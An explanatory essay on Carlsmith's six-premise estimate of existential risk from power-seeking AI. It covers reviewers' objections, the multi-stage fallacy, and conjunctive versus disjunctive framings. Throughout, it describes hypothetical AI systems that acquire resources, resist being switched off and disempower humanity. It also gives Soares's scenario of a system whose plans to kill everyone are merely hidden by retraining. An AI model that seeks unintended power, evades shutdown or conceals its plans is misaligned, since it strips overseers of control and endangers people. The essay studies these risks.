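# Recasting the six-premise argument about power-seeking AI as a chain of required successes

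## The six-premise report and its reviewers

The argument from power-seeking AI holds that people may build AI systems more capable than themselves, fail to give those systems the right objectives, and permanently lose control of them. Joe Carlsmith, a research analyst at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, split one version of this argument into six premises in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (April 2021). He gave each premise a probability and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Two of his reviewers, Nate Soares and Eli Lifland, gave much higher figures and thought the difference was partly due to how the argument was laid out.

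Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would count, and so could a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control over what becomes of them. Carlsmith's 5% covers only catastrophes caused by AI systems seeking power nobody meant them to have. It excludes cases where AI gives the wrong people too much power and cases where faulty objectives do terrible harm without power-seeking, so it is lower than his estimate for AI as a whole would be.

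### The systems in question

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. Agentic planning means that the system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model also represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. A chess engine beats every human player and looks many moves ahead, but it is not an APS system, because skill at chess brings little power and the engine has no model of anything beyond the board.

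Carlsmith worries about systems with all of these properties because money, computing capacity and freedom from being switched off are useful for almost any objective. A system that plans well and understands its situation may therefore have reason to acquire them, whatever its final objective is. He contrasts losing control of such a system with a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown, where the damage is serious but passive. The system would be working against people's efforts to contain it.

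An APS system is PS-misaligned (PS stands for "power-seeking") if problems with its objectives dispose it to seek power in ways its designers did not intend. A system that gathers power on its owner's orders is therefore not PS-misaligned, however much harm it does, and neither is one that causes damage through an ordinary malfunction. Carlsmith also uses a fairly forgiving standard of safety, which he calls practical PS-alignment. A system meets it if it does not seek power in unintended ways on the inputs it will in fact receive, even if it would do so on others.

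### Six probabilities and their product

In the report, every premise after the first ends with a vertical bar and the numbers of the premises before it. The bar means "given", so the figure attached to such a premise is a conditional probability, the probability that the premise is true if the earlier ones are.

A dinner planned in a garden shows why the condition matters. The dinner will happen only if the evening is dry and the guests come. It is conjunctive because it needs both, while its cancellation is disjunctive because either rain or absent guests would be enough. If the chance of a dry evening is 70%, and the chance that the guests come on a dry evening is 90%, the dinner has a 0.70 × 0.90 = 63% chance of happening and a 37% chance of being cancelled. The 90% has to be the figure for dry evenings because guests tend to stay at home in the rain, so their average attendance in all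 weathers would make the dinner seem less likely than it is.

Catastrophe by Carlsmith's route is conjunctive in the same way. All six premises must be true, so one false premise is enough to avoid it. The table gives the premises in plain words, with the short labels Carlsmith used when he tabulated his reviewers' answers. The last column shows the running product of the probabilities.

| Premise | Claim, for the period up to 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
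|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. High-impact failures | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
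| 5. Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for timelines is the least argued of the six. It came from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which drew on other Open Philanthropy research, and he invited readers who disagreed to put in their own number. He gave incentives 80% because he expected planning and strategic awareness to be necessary, or at least very helpful, for much of what people want AI to do. The remaining 20% mostly reflects the possibility that collections of specialised systems will do that work instead. He uses "incentives" in a slightly unusual sense. If people want tables and only flammable ones can be made, then in his sense there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though every buyer would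 prefer a fire-resistant one.

Carlsmith gave alignment difficulty only 40%, even though he expected full alignment to be very hard, because the premise is a comparison. It requires safe systems to be much harder to build than unsafe systems *that someone would still want to deploy*. He thought that ordinary testing would expose many faults before release, unless a system was successfully hiding them, and that the prospect of regulation, liability and public anger would put developers off doubtful products. He weighed this against the fact that machine learning developers search for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, but do not directly control or understand the objectives that result.

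Carlsmith thought serious failures more likely than not if the first three premises hold, because someone would then be building systems that are both dangerous and tempting, and he was pessimistic about international coordination to stop the least careful developers. He went no higher than 65% partly because he expected warning shots, meaning serious but survivable AI failures that could prompt corrective action. The threshold for serious failure is $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. That is far short of the end of human control, and a world that had just suffered such losses might still recover, which is the main reason disempowerment gets no more than 40%. Carlsmith wrote that he had not thought very much about the last premise, but that the permanent and unintended disempowerment of humanity was very likely to ruin most of what its future could have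 been worth.

The two 40% figures account for most of the reduction in the total. Doubling both and leaving the others unchanged would raise the product from about 5% to about 21%. Carlsmith was open about how loosely he held these estimates. When he used low-end and high-end values for every premise, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and he reported that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He added that he would raise the total by a percentage point or two to account for omitted routes, in which the catastrophe occurs even though one of the listed premises is false.

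Carlsmith chose the year 2070, which has no special role in the reasoning, because he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. A later date would raise the estimate, and so would assuming that APS systems will arrive. Without the 65% for timelines, his other five figures multiply to about 8%.

### From draft to published chapter

The report has gone through several versions, and its estimate of the risk has changed. Carlsmith (2021) made the draft public on 28 April 2021 in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He invited feedback and noted that the views were his own, not Open Philanthropy's. Open Philanthropy then solicited outside reviews, and in December 2021 Carlsmith posted the ones whose reviewers agreed to publication. The collection grew to twelve reviews by philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters,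 two of them anonymous. Most reviewers gave a probability for each premise and an overall probability, which ranged from far below 1% to above 77%.

Soares's review was one of these. It was public by 8 December 2021, when an Alignment Newsletter (2021) episode covered both the report and the review.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report raising his estimate to above 10%. He did not give new probabilities for the premises, so readers who want to see how the estimate is built up still have to use those from April 2021. On 16 June 2022 he posted the report as a preprint, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), with the May update in the abstract, and he revised it on 13 August 2024. Lifland's review was added to the collection on 14 October 2022.

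In 2023, a larger group of 21 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate prediction, reviewed the report and answered nearly the same survey as the earlier reviewers. Open Philanthropy had recommended a $231,000 contract with the company Good Judgment for the review. The superforecasters' combined forecasts date from May, and Carlsmith added them to his collection on 18 October.

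Meanwhile, Carlsmith had cut the report to less than half its length. He announced the shorter version on 22 March 2023 (Carlsmith (2023), in *[Linkpost] Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*). Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad included it as the chapter "Existential risk from power-seeking AI" in *Essays on Longtermism*, which Oxford University Press published on 2 September 2025.

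The chapter keeps the six premises. David Thorstad, who co-edited the book and reviewed the draft, has since criticized the argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026). He takes his list of premises directly from the 2025 text, still with the 2070 date, and notes that Carlsmith makes each one conditional on those before it. The chapter's conclusion is less specific about probabilities than the 2021 report. In the passage that Carlsmith quoted when he announced the shorter version, he puts the overall risk within his lifetime at greater than 10%, but describes the steps in words. He considers affordable and powerful AI agents "more likely than not", expects strong incentives, and finds it "quite plausible" that keeping such systems from seeking power will be difficult. These phrases can't be multiplied, so the dispute over multiplication concerns the 2021 figures.

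### Soares and Lifland

Nate Soares was at the time executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers were among the most pessimistic about advanced AI. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, called the report clear and well reasoned, agreed that the risk was at least 5%, and thought that number much too low. Most of his review discusses how soon advanced AI will come, how hard alignment is, and how badly governments and companies would respond to a warning shot. He criticizes the argument's form in a separate part near the end. The published text includes Carlsmith's replies next to the passages they answer, along with summaries of some of Soares's responses.

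Eli Lifland, a forecaster who has worked with the group Samotsvety, assigned probabilities to Carlsmith's six premises and reached an overall estimate of 30%. He described his objection to the framing as similar to Soares's, but put it in his own words.

Soares objected that splitting catastrophe into steps and multiplying their probabilities tends to give too low an answer, an error he calls the multi-stage fallacy. He said Carlsmith should also have listed the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. Lifland objected that Carlsmith had framed the task as avoiding a catastrophe. He said Carlsmith should also have considered how likely the world is to reach a stable state where catastrophe is very unlikely and that no AI developer anywhere would then upset.

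## Why multiplying steps can give too low a probability

Carlsmith's multiplication relies on the chain rule, a basic theorem of probability. For three claims A, B and C, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

where the vertical bar again means "given". The rule follows from the definition of a conditional probability. P(B|A) is the probability that A and B are both true, divided by the probability that A is true. Multiplying it by P(A) cancels the division and leaves the probability of A and B together, and the third factor brings in C in the same way. The claims can be as closely connected as you like, and a longer argument simply adds more factors.

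The rule is always true, so multiplying doesn't make an answer too low. When an answer is too low, either someone has used too low a figure for at least one step, or the outcome can happen without all of the steps. A reader of the dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the equation itself is wrong.

The original name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares worked. His March 2016 Facebook post, *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, describes people who list the stages leading to an outcome, give each a probability, multiply, and end up with a small number. He had previously called this the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than one of its own parts, and he complained that people used the warning against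 it to make almost any event look improbable. He blamed three errors: failing to take the earlier stages into account when estimating later ones, overlooking other routes to the outcome, and giving every stage a middling probability.

Carlsmith cited the post in 2021, alongside three cautions about his own estimate that match Yudkowsky's errors closely:

- (I) People may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises are true and to update on that, so they may treat the premises as less connected than they are.
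- (II) The result may depend too much on the number of premises, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability.
- (III) The conclusion might be true even if some of the premises are false.

### Updating too little on earlier steps

Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast by the election statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver thought Trump would have to get through six stages: an early free-for-all, a period of heavier scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire contests, the thinning of the field, the collection of delegates, and an endgame. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance or less at each stage, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%.

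By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance that Trump would pass the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put it at 74%. Yudkowsky accepted that a low estimate might have been reasonable at the start. He thought the mistake was in the last two figures, which should have assumed that Trump had already succeeded four times and was therefore a much stronger candidate than Silver had believed. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had instead pictured Trump as he was in August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring.

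Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, found a different problem with Silver's reasoning. Every candidate faced a similar series of hurdles, so his reasoning would give each of the original 17 about a 2% chance. Those chances add up to only 34%, although one of the 17 was almost certain to win. They argued that the stages were connected because whatever helps a candidate win one stage tends to help in the others, and because winning creates momentum.

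The case is weaker evidence against multiplication than it may seem. Silver later acknowledged that his early estimates of Trump's chances had not come from a statistical model, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. The market price in March also reflected everything bettors had learned by then, such as the polls, whereas Silver needed a probability given only that Trump had survived four stages. But that extra information is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 25% and 74%.

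An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose an outcome requires six steps, and the chance of each depends on the skill of the people attempting them, which is unknown. There is a 50% chance that they are skilled, in which case each step has a 90% chance of success. Otherwise, each step has a 30% chance. Someone who considers any single step in isolation will correctly put it at 60%, the average of the two. Multiplying six of these estimates gives 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. But the true probability that all six steps succeed is the average of 0.9⁶ (about 53%) and 0.3⁶ (less than 0.1%), which is about 27%, almost six times as high.

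The chain rule also gives 27% if each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. A success is three times as likely in a skilled world as in an unskilled one, so the first success raises the probability of being in a skilled world from 50% to 75%. The probability that the second step succeeds is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75%. The table shows the calculation for the remaining steps.

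| Step | Probability of a skilled world before the step | Probability of the step, given earlier successes | Running product | Running product if every step stays at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% | 36% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 38% | 22% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 33% | 13% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 30% | 7.8% |
| 6 | Over 99% | 90% | 27% | 4.7% |

The skill in this illustration is a common cause, an underlying fact that makes several steps likely or unlikely together. Soares made a similar point when he wrote that if one or two surprising steps on the list happen, some underlying force probably makes the later steps likely too. He explained Silver's error in the same way. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested estimating the common cause directly. In the discussion of Carlsmith's draft, he gave the example of people competently pursuing a goal,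 where most of the uncertainty is about how hard and how effectively they are trying.

Yudkowsky thought that even people who know the rule find this error hard to avoid, because they change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one. He offered this as an observation, not an experimental result.

Carlsmith's six figures were conditional from the start, so he did not do the equivalent of multiplying 60% by itself. We can't tell from the figures alone whether he raised the later ones far enough. They don't rise steadily as they do in the table, but his premises also differ in how demanding they are, while the six steps in the illustration are equally hard. He later wrote, in his replies to Soares, that he had been thinking about revising his 40% for disempowerment, because the worlds where AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage and those where they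 take over completely might overlap more than he had allowed.

He also looked for common causes that might connect his premises. His main candidates were a very fast increase in AI capabilities, civilisation's general incompetence, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about AI. He included the last, which concerns whose judgement to trust, because he saw little connection in the world itself between how easy alignment is and how soon advanced AI will arrive. If someone with a worked-out view of AI has predicted all of the premises, and the first few come true, that is a reason to trust that person about the rest.

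An earlier step can also make a later one less likely. A trillion-dollar failure would show that AI systems were dangerous and poorly controlled, which raises the probability of disempowerment, but it might also frighten governments into acting, which lowers it. How far to update therefore depends on how one expects governments to respond, and Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about that too.

### Reluctance to give extreme probabilities

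Someone who takes full account of the earlier steps may still be reluctant to give any step a probability as high as 95% or 99%. This reluctance has a small effect on one step, but the effect compounds as steps are multiplied. If each of six steps has a 95% chance, the product is 74%, but at 80% each it is 26%. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* has an example with 24 steps, in which a person who gives each step 95% and treats them as independent gets 29% for the whole. To reach 90%, that person would have to give every step about 99.6%.

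If the probabilities are right, the number of steps does not change the answer. If a step with an 80% chance is divided into four equally demanding parts, each part should get about 95%, because 0.95⁴ is roughly 80%. Someone who instead gives each part 80%, thinking that a sensible figure for an uncertain claim, ends up with 41%. Soares proposed a test along these lines, in which conditional probabilities should become so extreme that dividing the argument further could not lower the total.

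Yudkowsky thought the danger was greatest for people who had read about overconfidence. The markets gave Trump a 74% chance, which implied roughly a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and an 80% chance of then winning the convention. Yudkowsky wrote that a forecaster who gave such figures without a market to point to would have sounded overconfident. Some readers were unpersuaded, and one replied that people trusting flimsy, oversimplified models too much was a far bigger worry than people being underconfident for this reason. Yudkowsky also warned that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

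Soares argued that if people try to look "reasonably uncertain" about each of n steps, their answer will drift towards 1 in 2ⁿ, because they'll treat each step as something like a coin toss. That is 1 in 64, or about 1.5%, for six steps and 1 in 8, or 12.5%, for three. He chose these lengths because Carlsmith had also written a three-premise version of the argument, partly in response to caution (II). Soares noted that Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two figures and close to their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is 4.4%, and he worried that the 5% came mostly from the argument's format.

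That closeness is weak evidence, because any estimate between 2% and 12% would have fallen between the two figures. Carlsmith's six probabilities also aren't especially close to 50%. They range from 40% to 95%, and their product is more than three times 1 in 64. If the format had determined the answer, the three-premise version should have come out about eight times higher than the six-premise one, yet both come to about 5%. This agreement is not strong evidence for Carlsmith's estimate either, because he deliberately made the versions consistent, and he warned that biases (I) and (II) could remain.

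Years later, in a comment on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, Yudkowsky cited Carlsmith's 5% as an example of the fallacy. He mocked the report for allowing only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Another commenter pointed out that this misdescribes the premise, which concerns *strong incentives* to build APS systems, a narrower category than agentic AI, and said that 90% would be more accurate. The 80% has little effect on the total, since raising it to 100% would move the product only from 5.1% to 6.4%. A critic who blames the low total on a reluctance to give high probabilities would have to show that alignment difficulty and disempowerment deserved much more than 40% each, and answer the reasons Carlsmith gave for both figures.

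### Omitted routes

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability that all of them happen. If the outcome can also happen when one step fails, it is more probable than the product, even if every figure is correct. In a small example from Silver's list, Trump collected so many delegates in the fifth stage that there was no convention fight, so the sixth stage was unnecessary. Yudkowsky did not think this error played a critical role in Silver's forecast, but he had often seen it elsewhere.

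Carlsmith accepted that caution (III) applied to his argument and called his estimate a lower bound. He gave several examples of omitted routes:

- Developers might deploy a PS-misaligned APS system by accident, although nobody found it attractive to deploy.
- Someone might build such systems without strong incentives, for instance out of scientific curiosity.
- Systems that do not count as APS systems might seek power in unintended ways.

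In his replies to Soares, he added the possibility that alignment turns out to be easy and people still fail at it. More exact premises would have made the problem worse because, as he noted, overly precise definitions can leave out relevant scenarios.

Carlsmith called the percentage point or two he would add for such routes "especially unprincipled". That would raise the estimate to 6% or 7%, so the omitted routes would make up between a sixth and a little under a third of the total risk. A few days after the draft appeared, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, suggested in the comments that the multi-stage fallacy might explain why he and Carlsmith disagreed so much. Carlsmith replied that he did not think his examples made up more than, say, half of the risk. He argued that few of his premises could be false in a world where power-seeking AI had caused an existential catastrophe, because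 the timelines premise is easy to satisfy and almost any such catastrophe would involve enormous damage and the disempowerment of humanity. That leaves incentives and alignment difficulty as the premises most likely to fail.

Soares gave omitted routes more weight. When Carlsmith asked which ones he had in mind, Soares named mainly accidental deployment, along with strange and surprising ways some clause of Carlsmith's conditions might fail. This second category is hard to quantify, and Soares did not say how much probability it should get. He may well be right that a list written in 2021 would miss something, but the same is true of almost any list. Even if half of the total risk lay outside the premises, which is about the most Carlsmith was willing to grant, his 5% would become 10%. That is still far below Soares's own estimate, so most of their disagreement must be about the premises.

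### Replies to the charge

Yudkowsky's post included a second example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that future doctors could revive people whose bodies or brains were frozen at death. He had listed about thirty things that could go wrong and multiplied the chances of avoiding them.

Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were already conditional, as a footnote in the original explained. For example, his probability that the cryonics company would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed first. He had also tried to imagine the later stages properly. He thought simulating a revived person was unlikely to be too expensive, because a world that had got that far would almost certainly have cheap and powerful computers. He saw no alternative route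 worth including, since he put the probability of physical revival without a simulation at under 0.1%.

He conceded more on the other points. He wrote that it is "really hard" to put yourself in the position of someone who has watched the earlier steps happen, and he counted this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He also admitted that his first version had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, and he corrected this in a later version. But he denied having wanted a low answer. He had decided before building the model how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up for cryonics, and he said he would have signed up if the result had been above that threshold.

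Kaufman thought that estimating in steps was generally a good method. He pointed out that businesses routinely use it to predict how many people will buy something, by working out what share of them gets through each stage. He wrote that these predictions do fairly well, and much better than direct estimates of the overall rate. The comparison helps his case less than he suggests, because a business can count how many of the people who reached one stage went on to the next. Its figures are therefore conditional without anyone having to imagine that the earlier steps succeeded. Forecasts about cryonics or advanced AI have no such counts behind them. But Kaufman was right that it would take many more than Yudkowsky's two examples to find out whether the method usually helps or hurts.

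Gregory Lewis, who commented on Carlsmith's draft, wrote that good forecasters often break questions into a chain of steps, although the longest chain he could remember evaluating had four. He thought the method worked in geopolitics because people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen. Working through the steps from, say, a border clash to a war usually lowers the estimate, which makes it more accurate in those cases.

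Much the same argument took place again after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and multiplied five stages of his own:

- a 90% chance that people build superintelligent AI
- a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align it
- a 30% chance that better methods fail too
- a 40% chance that people do not shut it down after a near miss
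- an 80% chance that it is then able to disempower humanity

The blogger's result is 2.6%. He knew about the multi-stage fallacy and said he wasn't committing it, because he had explicitly conditioned each stage on the ones before. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that saying so is not enough. He objected in particular to the blogger's appeal to the "outside view" on each step, which in practice meant a general sense of uncertainty. Harms pointed out that someone using that method could give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, which sounds cautious for any one year, and end up with a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within the century.

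Harms is right that good intentions don't guarantee good conditional probabilities. But it is just as hard to prove from five percentages that someone estimated them badly, because the figures don't show how carefully that person imagined the earlier stages. A critic has to say which figure is too low and what the estimate failed to take into account. Harms went on to do this, disputing the blogger's stages one by one.

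Carlsmith answered the general charge by arguing that the alternatives have faults too. Compressing an argument into very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many separate things have to happen. People who judge a vivid story as a whole may then commit the original conjunction fallacy. He wrote that a bias in one method of estimating doesn't show that another method is better, and that some outcomes do require many things to be true. He thought it might be valuable to expand his argument into many more premises, to bring out requirements that the six had left hidden, but he did not attempt it.

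He also doubted that the method was the main source of disagreement. He expected his critics to dispute his figures for the premises, not just his use of a multi-step argument, and asked them to say which figures they would change.

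## From six failures to three required successes

Soares wanted Carlsmith to frame the question in terms of survival as well as catastrophe. In the appendix to his 2021 report, Carlsmith had already restated his argument in three other ways, one with fewer premises and two in terms of things going well. Soares thought none of them addressed his objection, because all three were the original argument in different words.

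### The appendix versions

Carlsmith began with a "shorter negative" version, in which three premises must all be true for the catastrophe to occur by 2070:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
- It is much harder to build APS systems that would not in practice seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (35%).
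- Deployed PS-misaligned systems disempower people on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%).

The product is 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 4.6%, which he rounded to 5%. He dropped the incentives premise and merged the premises about high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe into one.

The probability of alignment difficulty fell from 40% to 35% because it is no longer conditional on strong incentives to build APS systems. Carlsmith thought that without those incentives, an unsafe system would be less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. His numbers imply about a 15% chance of alignment difficulty in that case. The six-premise version gives strong incentives an 80% chance and alignment difficulty a 40% chance given those incentives, so the chance of both is 32%. The remaining three percentage points of the 35% must come from the 20% of cases without strong incentives,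 and 3 is 15% of 20.

The shorter version gives a slightly lower total than the longer one, 4.6% against 5.1%, but it should give a slightly higher one, because dropping a premise can only add scenarios. Carlsmith said differences of this size were noise, and he was surely right, but the gap means he made the versions agree only roughly.

He then turned the premises round. The "shorter positive" version has three reassuring claims:

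- It will not be possible and affordable to build APS systems before 2070 (35%).
- If it is, safe systems will not be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones (65%).
- If they are much harder, deployed systems will still not disempower people on a catastrophic scale (80%).

Multiplying these figures would be a mistake, because any one of the claims is enough to avoid the catastrophe. Each figure applies only where the claims before it have turned out false, so the calculation is

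0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.35 + 0.4225 + 0.182 = 0.9545

The 0.35 is the probability that the technology does not arrive in time, the 0.4225 that it arrives but alignment is not so hard, and the 0.182 that it arrives and alignment is hard but people keep control anyway. These cases do not overlap, so their probabilities can be added. The total of about 95% is what remains after subtracting the 4.55% probability of catastrophe from 100%.

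Carlsmith also wrote a positive version with all six premises and again reported a total of about 95%. The table shows how much each way of avoiding the catastrophe contributes to that total.

| What goes right before 2070 | Probability, if nothing above it went right | Contribution, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are not both possible and affordable. | 35% | 35.0 |
| There are no strong incentives to build them. | 20% | 13.0 |
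| Safe systems are not much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones. | 60% | 31.2 |
| Unintended power-seeking does not cause damage on the scale of $1 trillion. | 35% | 7.3 |
| Power-seeking stops short of permanently disempowering nearly everyone. | 60% | 8.1 |
| Disempowerment is not an existential catastrophe. | 5% | 0.3 |
| **Total** | | **94.9** |

More than a third of the total comes from the first row, where the only success is that the technology is late. People in those worlds may still face the whole problem after 2070. Carlsmith described the total as the chance of avoiding scenarios like the one in his report, which is not quite the probability of survival, because it includes worlds where a catastrophe happens by a route he omitted. His 5% is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and his 95% is an upper bound on the chance of escaping it.

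### Why one lucky break is enough

Carlsmith's positive versions are disjunctive because the opposite of "all of these happen" is "at least one of them fails". Logicians know this as one of De Morgan's laws, after the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan. For three claims, it is

not (A and B and C) = (not A) or (not B) or (not C)

Negating a conjunctive argument therefore always produces a disjunctive one. If catastrophe requires all six failures, preventing any one of them is enough to avoid it.

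Engineers use the same rule when they study how machines break down. A fault tree is a diagram that traces a system's failure back to the failure of its parts. An AND gate means that several parts must fail together, and an OR gate means that one failure is enough. According to *Fault / Success Tree Analysis*, a chapter in a reliability manual, an engineer can convert the fault tree into a success tree for the same machine by changing every failed part in the diagram to a working one and swapping all the AND and OR gates.

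Converting a fault tree into a success tree doesn't change how likely a system is to work. Suppose a plane can fly on either of its two engines, and each engine independently has a 10% chance of failing. The plane crashes only if both fail, so it has a 1% chance of crashing and a 99% chance of staying in the air. Now suppose an old-fashioned string of Christmas lights has two bulbs, each with an independent 90% chance of working. The string lights up only if both bulbs work, so it has an 81% chance of lighting up. The lights are less reliable than the plane because they need both bulbs while the plane needs only one engine, and this is true whichever kind of tree an engineer draws.

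In Carlsmith's positive version, humanity is like a plane with several engines, any one of which can keep it in the air. Soares thought survival was more like the string of lights.

Soares made this objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He gave the three-premise version some credit, because guessing 50% for each premise lowers the final probability less when there are fewer premises. But he wrote that the positive framing did not address his criticism at all. If any one of three reassuring claims is enough for survival, people who guess 50% for each will give survival a 7 in 8 chance. With six claims, they will give it 63 in 64, or about 98%. Soares therefore found it "no consolation" that a conjunctive 5% had become a disjunctive 95%.

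Soares added that Carlsmith might have written the positive versions to deal with some other problem. Carlsmith confirmed this, saying he had worried about readers who think it virtuous to be sceptical and so give a low probability to any claim they are shown.

A positive version can expose that habit. With the three-premise negative version, a reader who gives every claim 30% puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.3³, or 2.7%. With the positive version, the same reader gives 30% to each *reassuring* claim, so the chance that all three are false is 0.7³, or 34%. Getting such different answers from two versions of one argument would show the reader that something was wrong. But a reader who gives every claim 50% gets 12.5% from both versions, so comparing them reveals no problem. Carlsmith's positive versions can catch indiscriminate scepticism, but not the reluctance to give extreme probabilities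 that worried Soares.

They probably caught nothing in Carlsmith's own case. Every figure in his positive versions is exactly 100% minus the matching figure in the negative ones, because he set out to make them consistent. He wrote that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises, so rewording them probably did little to protect him from bias, although he found the cross-checking "at least somewhat helpful".

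### Soares's three requirements

Soares gave an example of the kind of argument he wanted. It has a positive framing, like Carlsmith's, but it is conjunctive. For humanity to reach 2070 alive, it runs, we need all three of the following:

- at least 20 years to prepare
- an alignment problem that turns out to be "pretty easy"
- a research culture that is competent and conscious of alignment

Soares imagined someone who wants to appear suitably uncertain and gives these requirements probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. The chance of survival is then 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 22.5%. He used these numbers, which he said were not his own, to show what a positively framed conjunctive argument feels like.

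As in Carlsmith's argument, the figures have to be conditional, so the 60% is the chance of a competent research culture given at least 20 years to prepare and a fairly easy alignment problem.

The difference from Carlsmith's positive versions is clearest with alignment, which appears in both. In Carlsmith's, people avoid the catastrophe if safe systems are not much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, whatever else happens. In Soares's example, an easy alignment problem is only one of three requirements, and people still fail if they have too little time to solve it or if those working on it are careless.

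Soares did not defend each of the three requirements separately, but he discussed their subjects elsewhere in his review. On timing, he put the chance of human-level AI within about fifty years above 80%. He wrote that he wouldn't be too shocked to learn that some group was already on the brink of it. He thought that news might not come for ten or twenty years, but could also come in two. When Carlsmith asked how his estimate would change if such AI arrived only after 2070, he replied that humanity's odds would be much better.

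He thought alignment only had to be too hard to finish in the short interval between the first team having a sufficiently capable system and someone deploying one. It did not have to be harder than every technical problem people had faced before. He compared the hope that alignment might not be very hard to a programmer's hope that "maybe my code won't have bugs".

He had little faith in the research culture either. He expected AI researchers to be about as competent at alignment when it mattered as they were in 2021. In one scenario he described, developers discover that their system is making plans to kill everyone, retrain it until the plans no longer appear, and go ahead despite warnings that they have only hidden the problem. He expected the future to be more like the war in *Catch-22*, where everyone fumbles, than the one in *Saving Private Ryan*. Carlsmith replied that if the head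 of a leading laboratory saw plans like that, the reaction would be substantially bigger than retraining.

Soares also thought that it is harder for people to secure survival than for an AI system to cause a catastrophe. People would have to do something fairly delicate, such as deploying one system in a way that stops all others from destroying the world, and then leave control with a process that will make good use of the future. A system indifferent to people could choose from a much wider range of cruder, more destructive actions. If Soares is right, this is a reason to expect survival to have several requirements, and it does not depend on how anyone lays out the probabilities.

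For his own estimate, however, Soares used Carlsmith's three-premise version rather than a chain of required successes. He gave the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a 77% chance of catastrophe. The remaining 23% is close to the 22.5% in his example but is calculated differently. Fifteen of the 23 points come from the 15% chance that the technology does not arrive by 2070, and Soares said that most of his hope of survival came from having more time than he expected. In this calculation, as in Carlsmith's, one favorable outcome is enough to avoid catastrophe.

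### Two conjunctive accounts

Soares wanted people to make both kinds of argument and then reconcile them, not to replace Carlsmith's argument with the three requirements. He wrote that a conjunctive account of catastrophe is easy to reconcile with a *disjunctive* account of survival but hard to reconcile with a conjunctive account of survival.

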